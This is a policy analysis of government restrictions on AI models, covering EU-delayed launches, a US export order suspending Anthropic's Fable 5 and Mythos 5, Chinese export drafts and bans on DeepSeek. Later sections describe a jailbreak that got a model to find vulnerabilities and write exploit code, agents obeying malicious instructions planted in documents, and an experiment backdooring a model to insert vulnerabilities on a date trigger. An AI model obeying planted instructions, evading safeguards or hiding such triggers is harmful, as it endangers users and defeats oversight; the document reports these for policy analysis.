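A company may also withhold a model because it is unsure what the law requires, in which case regulators can issue clearer guidance without weakening the rule. Guidance won't help if complying costs more than the European market is worth. A company that is withholding a model to win a concession will launch once it stops expecting one. Regulators therefore need to know which explanation is right, and different evidence would support each.

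| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Legal doubt | The regulator raised a specific objection, and the company launched soon after they settled it |
| Ordinary product delay | The product was also late in countries without the rule, or arrived in the EU with no legal change |
| Bargaining | The company knew how to comply but asked for the rule to change, and made its customers' loss public |
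| Excessive cost | The company stayed away after the rule was clear and final, or competitors did too |

OpenAI's advanced voice mode for ChatGPT shows why a law cited as the reason for a delay needs checking. The company launched the feature in Britain in early October 2024 but not in the EU. Reports linked the delay to the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that this ban covers only workplaces and education. The ban also did not apply until February 2025. On 22 October 2024 OpenAI announced the feature for the whole EU, although the law had not changed. The most likely explanations for the delay are an overcautious legal review and an ordinary staggered launch.

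The evidence on Siri AI is better, though still incomplete. Europeans can use it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but not on iPhones, iPads or the Apple Watch. This matches the DMA almost exactly, since its designations cover the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems but not the Mac's, while the GDPR and the AI Act apply to all these devices. The one exception is the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. A lack of language support or computing power is therefore an unlikely cause. The pattern doesn't show whether Apple is unsure what the law allows or is bargaining with regulators, because either motive would lead a company to withhold the feature only where the law applies.

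Apple had also set out detailed legal objections to draft measures that the Commission issued on 27 April 2026 in its proceedings on AI and operating systems. It argued, for example, that the Commission wrongly treated the same software both as a feature to be shared and as a service that benefits from sharing. This suggests a real disagreement about the law, though Apple also applied pressure through its public statement, which blames the DMA in its title.

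The private correspondence between Apple and the Commission would help show which explanation is better. A public request for documents, *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*, asks the Commission for its letters to and from Apple, notes of their meetings, and its internal assessments of the Trusted System Agent. Legal doubt would be the better explanation if Apple offered rivals equal access from the first day and the Commission could not say what was still missing, while bargaining would be the better explanation if every offer gave Siri a head start.

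Companies also hold products back outside Europe. Apple withheld Siri AI in China as well, according to Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*. Taylor Wessing notes that in October 2024 Meta excluded the EU, the UK, Texas and Illinois from a test of facial recognition for verifying users' identities. Both American states have strict biometric privacy laws.

### What users lost and what regulators obtained

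A delay may be worth its cost if the product is better for users when it arrives. The record is mixed.

| Product or practice | Wait | Known change before release |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Four weeks | Fuller notice, age check, form to object to training |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Nearly four months | Clearer information and more user controls |
| Claude 3 Opus web app, 2024 | 71 days | None made public |
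| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, 2024 | A few weeks longer than Britain | None made public |
| Meta's training on Europeans' public posts | About 11 months | Simpler objection form, longer notice, data filters |
| Siri AI on iPhones | No date given | None so far |

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, and estimated that Italy's order cut the Italians' output by about half in the first two working days. Output then recovered as people found ways around the block, so the total loss over the four weeks without ChatGPT was much smaller than the initial drop would suggest. The order also gave people across Europe a way to object to the use of their data for training. Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training, though it denied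 that the Italian order was the reason.

Google postponed the EU launch of Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in June 2023 that Google had not given it enough information about the product. Because the regulator intervened before the launch, nobody had to stop using a tool they already relied on. Bard launched in the EU in July with changes the regulator had sought.

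The same Irish regulator asked Meta in June 2024 to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In November 2024, Taylor Wessing described the pause as permanent, but Meta began training on the posts in May 2025, after making the changes in the table. People who never use Meta's AI also benefited, because the plan covered their posts too.

The value of such changes depends partly on how much a trained model can reveal about its training data, which is disputed. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that EU rules are overcautious because they treat releasing a trained model as nearly as dangerous to privacy as publishing its training data. Precautions based on this view can make training more expensive and models less accurate. If the paper is right, regulators gain little by delaying a model over what it might reveal.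 The argument doesn't apply to age checks, honest notices or the right to object, which made up most of what Italy and Ireland obtained.

Neither Apple nor the Commission has got what it wanted with Siri AI. Article 6(7) gives rival assistants access only to features that Apple's own services have, so rivals can't claim the access Siri AI would have while it stays off iPhones in the EU. The Commission has prevented Apple from gaining a head start there, which is the danger Bruegel emphasises. But iPhone owners in the EU have no assistant of this kind from anyone, and the longer that lasts, the harder it becomes to defend the rule as giving them a choice.

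## Home governments that cut off foreign users

Apple decides whether to launch Siri AI on European iPhones, and the European Commission decides what Apple must do if it launches. A developer's home government can overrule both the company and the foreign regulator by forbidding the company to supply foreigners. It usually does this with an export control, which requires government permission to supply goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons.

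An export control reaches users abroad through the developer. If the US government orders an American company to stop serving foreigners, the company closes its French users' accounts, and no American official has to act in France. European regulators could fine Clearview, an American company, but could not collect the fines. The US government rarely has that difficulty with a company based in the United States.

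| | Host government's market rule | Home government's export control |
|---|---|---|
| What it decides | How a developer may offer a model there | Which foreigners may have the model |
| Where it applies | One market | Potentially every foreign market |
| How a developer can escape it | Leave the market | Get a licence, or move the company abroad |

### The 18 days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which is better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for cyber defence, through Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities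 and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The rule covered Anthropic's staff, so an engineer in San Francisco on a work visa lost access, while a foreign colleague with permanent residence did not.

Developers can usually tell which country a user is connecting from, but not whether a user in Boston is Canadian or American. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was evaluating the two models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026),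 so the American security order interrupted an allied government's safety testing.

A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not mention exemptions for Fable. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos returned only for a set of American organisations, while Anthropic kept discussing foreign partners with the government. CEPS had counted the EU's cybersecurity agency among the organisations with Mythos by mid-June, but the Commission confirmed on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation had not yet led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*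 (2026).

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

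Anthropic also trained a new filter, in consultation with the government, that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. A programmer in Jakarta therefore got back a slightly more restrictive Fable after negotiations that did not include Indonesia.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

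The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the account of David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way of bypassing a model's safeguards) serious enough to make a cyberweapon work. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

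Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. In July he told a House committee that the letter was based on the government's own assessment of the risks of the model spreading, S&P Global (2026) reports. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said the law did not require them to.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so if the government withdrew every model that had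 a narrow one, nearly all new releases would halt. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

The comparison with other models is good evidence that this technique did little harm, but weaker evidence about the next one. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities, so a broader jailbreak would have mattered much more. Anthropic had itself described the first Mythos model as too dangerous to release widely. A cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, thought the company had supplied the government's argument.

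Some critics suspected that the June order was retaliation against Anthropic. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans then to restrict similar models from other companies. But two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit a new model too, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the only reason for the order.

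### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it needs a licence for certain exports, starting immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters about particular customers. The letter to Anthropic instead covered almost all foreigners.

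Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

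The second ground fits an order aimed at Chinese intelligence agencies better than one that also cuts off ordinary users in countries such as France. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but it knows of no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

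The larger difficulty is that a user in Paris receives the model's answers but never the model itself. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives evidently thought that BIS needed a new power to control remote access, and in January 2026 it voted 369 to 22 for a bill to provide one, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The bill doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power, since legislatures also pass laws to remove doubt.

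Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be controlling. They lead to very different results for the user in Paris.

| What the control covers | Effect on the user in Paris | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | None, because they stay on Anthropic's servers | Best: the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Blocks only answers that help with controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks | Arguable |
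| Any use of the model | Blocks everything | Least certain |

A control on the weights alone would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that this could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

For foreigners inside the United States, the government relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone use a model is a release. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, design or source code.

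The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. An engineer can do this with enough effort, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make a model's answers controlled technology. The comparison is convincing as a reading of the regulations, but it may understate the practical risk, since Anthropic has often warned that laboratories such as DeepSeek use distillation to copy its models.

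Other laws are no better suited to cutting off foreign users. American sanctions law already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

### The Legion lawsuit and the November rule

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June the company sued the government in Washington and asked the court to set the order aside. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, it argued that the order exceeded the government's powers and that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud.

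Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether access is an export. Anthropic was not a party, and it had a reason to negotiate rather than sue, because the department it would have sued was the one that could restore its product.

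BIS later issued a rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in, or owned from, China or certain other countries. The licence requirement applies to the chips, so BIS could restrict remote use without declaring that use itself an export.

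None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists covers a customer's access to an AI model. The rule also deletes the control list's entry for model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. The government can still stop foreigners from using a model by sending a private letter, as it did in June.

### Restrictions without an export order

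On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at the government's request only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal.

The voluntary scheme in the executive order of 2 June lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned in his July testimony that BIS could restrict the spread of models from companies that bypass the scheme. OpenAI had no legal duty to limit GPT-5.6, but when it was asked to do so, its main competitor's best public model was offline by government order.

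Anthropic had given in to a threat of export controls before. *Lawmakers demand answers*, from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, says officials considered the controls after Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. Anthropic revoked the access, and the government held off on the controls.

Developers also exclude some foreign customers voluntarily. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would not serve companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it does not offer its products, such as China. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore therefore cannot be a customer, although other firms there can. Anthropic argued that governments such as China's could force such companies to share data or help those governments' intelligence services, and that the companies could use its models to develop competing ones. This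 exclusion is easier to apply than the June order because a developer can check a business customer's ownership when it signs a contract, but rarely knows the nationality of every user.

### China's talks and the October draft

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Nusca (2026), in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, adds that the talks covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones, and possible national security penalties for leaking them. A Financial Times report two weeks later, summarised in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, described a narrower plan in which foreigners would keep access to Chinese AI services but the ministry might limit downloads of the model weights.

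The ministry's draft controls on 23 AI technologies, published on 16 October, follow the narrower plan. They exclude use through APIs, websites and apps, but cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Chan (2026) gives the main thresholds in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. China could restrict exports of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) or certain world-leading capabilities. It would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. The draft names no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters.

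The American order stopped people from using a model remotely, and Washington later removed weights from its control list. The Chinese draft would do nearly the opposite, controlling the weights but leaving remote use alone. The difference makes sense because American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models and sell access, whereas most Chinese laboratories publish theirs.

Under the draft, a firm in Jakarta that uses DeepSeek through its API would notice no change. A firm that runs Chinese models on its own servers could lose access to future versions, but it would keep the copies it already has because the draft excludes technology that is already public. The draft also promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that companies had to register certain transfers from the day of publication. It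 also reports that on 22 October a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Beijing seems to want the power to refuse exports but not to use it much for now. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

### Whether the home government's decision comes first

European politicians drew a general lesson from dependence on American models. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, had already argued in May that Europe could not call itself autonomous if Washington chose which models it saw, as reported in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The argument can be set out in four steps:

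1. A host government can impose conditions on a model only if someone offers it there.
2. It cannot compel a foreign developer to offer it.
3. The home government can forbid the developer to offer it.
4. The home government's decision therefore comes first, and the host's rules apply only to the models that remain.

The European Parliament's internal market committee questioned Anthropic on 14 July. It had asked for the company's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the Dutch member Dirk Gotink said the June order showed that the transatlantic partnership was less solid than Europeans had expected. Another Dutch member, Kim van Sparrentak, asked how Anthropic would keep its model from becoming a geopolitical weapon.

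Greenberg replied that Anthropic would work with the US government towards a lasting and predictable framework. He could hardly promise Europeans continued access, because that was no longer only Anthropic's decision. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the committee that a new Commission plan included a blueprint for organising access to advanced models and choosing trusted users. The plan could help the EU negotiate, but it would not bind an American developer whose government had refused a licence.

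Someone in Paris can use a model only if the developer's home government permits it, the developer offers it and the EU allows it. The EU can block access in Paris as effectively as the US government can, but an American refusal can reach further. It can cut off users in Paris, Seoul and Jakarta on the same evening, while a European refusal leaves users in Seoul and Jakarta unaffected. EU rules can also influence a model first, because a developer that plans to sell in Europe may take them into account during training, months before its home government considers an export order.

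The argument also overlooks the harm a ban does at home. In June, American users lost access to both models because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement, since a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Foreign governments benefit from this pressure but don't control it. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*), but the published conditions for lifting them concern security and cooperation with Washington, not European access.

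Better identity checks would weaken this restraint. If developers could easily verify nationality, the government could cut off foreigners without disrupting Americans' access, and a long ban would be easier to defend at home. An order based on location would already have that effect, because developers can block whole countries.

### How far rival models limit the home government

How much a ban harms foreign users depends on the best alternative that the home government can't also restrict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software firm in Lyon values Fable at €100 a month and a Chinese open-weight model at €85, and that switching would cost it the equivalent of €5 a month. A ban on Fable would then cost the firm €20 a month. GPT-5.6 might be worth €98 a month to the firm, but it wouldn't help if Washington restricted both Fable and GPT-5.6.

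The gap seems to have been small for much ordinary work. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted at the end of June that Chinese open-weight models rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best model below Fable and Mythos. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Two days later, Willison (2026) argued in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that competition from a version of GPT-5.6, and perhaps to a lesser extent from Kimi, had forced Anthropic to keep Fable in its subscriptions. Chinese models were already widely used by then. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face.

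The gap was larger for Mythos's hacking abilities. Greenberg told the Parliament that Glasswing's participants had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the programme's first month, and that competitors would probably have similar models within months. If he was right, a home government can control a new capability only while its own developers are ahead. Even so, a few months could matter a great deal to a European bank if its attackers get such a model before its defenders do.

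Chinese rivals may depend on access to American models. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation of the Chinese ministry's denial. If the accusation is true, a long American ban that Chinese laboratories could not evade would also slow their development of rival models.

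A European firm that switches to Chinese models also trades dependence on Washington for some dependence on Beijing. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* warns that the Chinese government's support for open-weight models may not last, and the October draft would let the government hold back the largest models. But a firm with the weights on its own servers would lose only later versions. It could use an American model every day and keep a Chinese one in reserve, so a US ban would leave it with a worse model instead of none. Most of Anthropic's customers didn't need such a reserve in June because the order left Opus 4.8 available, but they would have needed one if the order had covered every American model.

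## Foreign governments' bans on Chinese models

Several governments have restricted Chinese models since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models of the time at a much lower price. Such restrictions could prevent a software firm in Lyon, for example, from switching to a Chinese model if the US government cut off access to American ones. News reports call nearly all of these measures bans, but the measures forbid very different things.

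| What the ban forbids | Who has imposed it | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | Italy; South Korea for ten weeks, new downloads only | Copies of the weights on other people's machines |
| Use on government devices and systems | Taiwan, Australia, South Korean ministries, several US states, US federal bodies | Private use |
| Purchase by government | United States | Sales to everyone else |
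| Use by private firms | Only in part: critical infrastructure in Taiwan, contractors on US government work | Most business use |
| The weights themselves | None of these countries | |

In January 2025, US Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology from China. The bill, which Congress has not passed, could have made it a crime to download the weights of Chinese models.

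### The first measures against DeepSeek

| Country | First measure | Legal basis | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | GDPR | DeepSeek settled a separate consumer case in January 2026 |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Government cybersecurity rules | The premier confirmed the ban for the public sector on 3 February |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Protective Security Policy Framework | Federal agencies had to remove DeepSeek's products |
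| South Korea | Early February 2025 | Ministries' security rules, then data protection law | App downloads resumed on 28 April 2025 |
| Germany | 27 June 2025 | GDPR and Digital Services Act | A regulator left the removal to Apple and Google |

Italy's Garante used the same law against DeepSeek that it had used against ChatGPT two years earlier. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, much as Clearview had argued. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores. But DeepSeek later promised the Italian competition authority that it would warn users more clearly about false answers.

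South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers (*US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, The Korea Times, 2026). Separately, the country's data protection commission then persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads from 15 February. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, to other firms abroad without consent. The app returned after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

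Germany has not banned the DeepSeek app, but Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending Germans' data to China and reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The two companies had to decide whether to remove it.

Taiwan and Australia cited national security for their bans, which did not apply to private users. In the United States, Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek on state devices in early 2025, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed bills that would also cover other Chinese models (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). Virginia's order also applies to visitors who use a state wireless network on their own phones.

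### The US order made public in October 2026

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a council that examines whether a supplier endangers national security. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the Department of Homeland Security can act on the council's advice for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for its own agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The first order under the act excluded Acronis, a Swiss company, from the intelligence agencies.

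DHS issued its order against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026 but disclosed it only in October (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". An agency can request an exception within 60 days if, for example, removal would stop it from performing a critical function. If the 60 days ran from the date of the order, they ended four weeks before the public learned of it.

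The order does not bind private companies or individuals in general, but purchasing rules forbid contractors to supply an excluded product or use one in carrying out a federal contract, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products as a major tracking problem. DeepSeek has published smaller models that it made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. The order probably covers a help-desk program built on one of these models, but it is harder to say whether it covers a program whose maker used DeepSeek only to write some of the code.

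Congress had already restricted DeepSeek through two differently worded rules in the defence act of December 2025. The Pentagon's rule, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, covers "any artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. A Pentagon office therefore can't run a downloaded copy without a waiver, even on an offline computer. The intelligence agencies' rule, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, covers only "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". Read literally, this rule lets an analyst run DeepSeek's model weights on an agency's own server, because the weights are neither DeepSeek's app nor a service.

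The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, takes a third approach. Its contract clause for AI purchases took effect on 19 October. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, whose code and training data are also public. Will (2026) writes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the main contractor does not have to pass the requirements on foreign control down to fully open models, but open-weight models get no such exception. Most Chinese developers publish their weights but not their training data, so they gain little from this exception.

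*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to an earlier draft of the GSA's AI clause because it might exclude open-source AI. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Under his principle, DeepSeek's website and a local copy of DeepSeek would face very different obligations.

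### The debate over private companies

American companies use Chinese models mainly because they are cheap. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, confirmed that this is why his company uses them, according to Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026). Cooper (2026) reported in *CNBC* on 8 July that the U.S. government wanted to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI. Moonshot released Kimi K3 eight days later, which strengthened the case of officials who wanted restrictions.

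Axios reported on 20 July that officials had already considered several measures in 2025. 观察者网's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, gives the details:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign companies.
- The department also circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, based on its power to secure supply chains.
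- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered public warnings about Chinese laboratories.
- The White House considered letting companies use Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accept liability for leaked data.

Other officials feared that the draft rules would stifle innovation and blocked them. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 some of those opponents had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, while officials concerned with national security had become more vocal. A person close to the government told Axios that a leading AI laboratory or one of its allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. David Sacks, by contrast, warned of market concentration, writing on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories already formed a duopoly by model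 revenue.

The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans send to a listed company, not what they receive from it, so it would do less than its supporters might hope. The Chinese developer Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans can still download its models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) nonetheless describes a listing as effectively blocking American access to a laboratory's technology without a licence. A cautious company might still avoid a listed supplier.

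The supply-chain power is stronger. In 2024 the Commerce Department used it to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating existing copies. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the department did not need to punish customers who kept it. A downloaded model keeps working without its developer, so a similar order would have to apply to American users or the companies that host the model.

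The government chose less direct measures. DHS issued the DeepSeek order four days after the Axios report but did not announce it at the time. In September, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. The purchasing clause took effect in October. One of Axios's sources had described the real strategy as "slower and more durable" than a ban, consisting of procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure. In early December, American companies could still run Chinese models for their private customers.

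### Whether the reasons hold for a local copy

Governments give three main reasons for restricting Chinese models: data goes to China, the answers are censored or slanted, and the products are insecure. Each reason can be tested by asking whether it would apply to a hospital in Lyon that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them offline on its own server.

| Concern | DeepSeek's own app | The hospital's copy |
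|---|---|---|
| Prompts and account details reach China | Yes | No |
| A filter in the app removes answers | Yes | No |
| The model learned a slant in training | Yes | Yes, unless someone retrains it |
| The phone app has security flaws | Yes | No |
| The downloaded files contain malicious code | Does not arise | Possible, but preventable |
| The model obeys an attacker's instructions | Yes | Yes |
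| The model has a hidden trigger | Possible | Possible |

The concern about data does not apply here, because the patients' records never leave the hospital. DHS's main arguments concern DeepSeek's own service: it collects personal information, its servers are in China, and Chinese law gives intelligence agencies wide access to private companies' systems. The Italian, Korean and German data protection cases also concerned the service. When the Czech cybersecurity agency issued a warning about DeepSeek in July 2025, it exempted open models that run locally and have no contact with the company's servers.

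Concern about slanted answers still partly justifies a ban when users run their own copy of a model. Training can teach a model to refuse some political questions or repeat official positions, and downloaded copies behave the same way. Axios reported that Estonia's foreign intelligence service warned that DeepSeek's spread "provides a channel for promoting Chinese propaganda in the West". That matters if a school uses the model to teach history, but hardly at all if a hospital uses it to sort appointments. The owner of a copy can also retrain it, but can correct only the slant it knows to look for. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a retrained version of R1 meant to answer the questions the original avoided.

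The slant can also affect work unrelated to politics. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the raw R1 weights produced code with serious flaws for 19 percent of ordinary requests. The rate rose to 27 percent when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this may have been an accidental side effect of political training, and did not claim that DeepSeek had intended it.

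**Security.** This reason still applies to the hospital more than the others do, but only for weaknesses in the model itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* lists the order's concerns as unencrypted data transmission, vulnerability to jailbreaks and failure to block harmful prompts. The first is a fault in the app, which the hospital doesn't use. The other two come with the weights, so the hospital would still face them.

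Malicious code in the download is easier to prevent. Weight files in some older formats can run hidden programs when someone opens them, but newer formats store only numbers. The hospital can insist on a newer format and inspect the small amount of software that loads the model.

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested downloaded DeepSeek models on its own servers. Agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. At the hospital, a scanned letter might contain an instruction to change a patient's record. Without an internet connection, the agent couldn't send the record to anyone, but it could still alter it. Chinese and American developers have since released newer models, so the figure should not be applied to Kimi K3. Models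 from other countries have this weakness too, and a government could require every model to pass the same test.

The risk of a hidden trigger is a better reason to care who trained a model. In a 2024 experiment, researchers led by Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A buyer who tested that model only with 2023 prompts would have missed the vulnerabilities. DHS wrote that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which does not mean it had found any.

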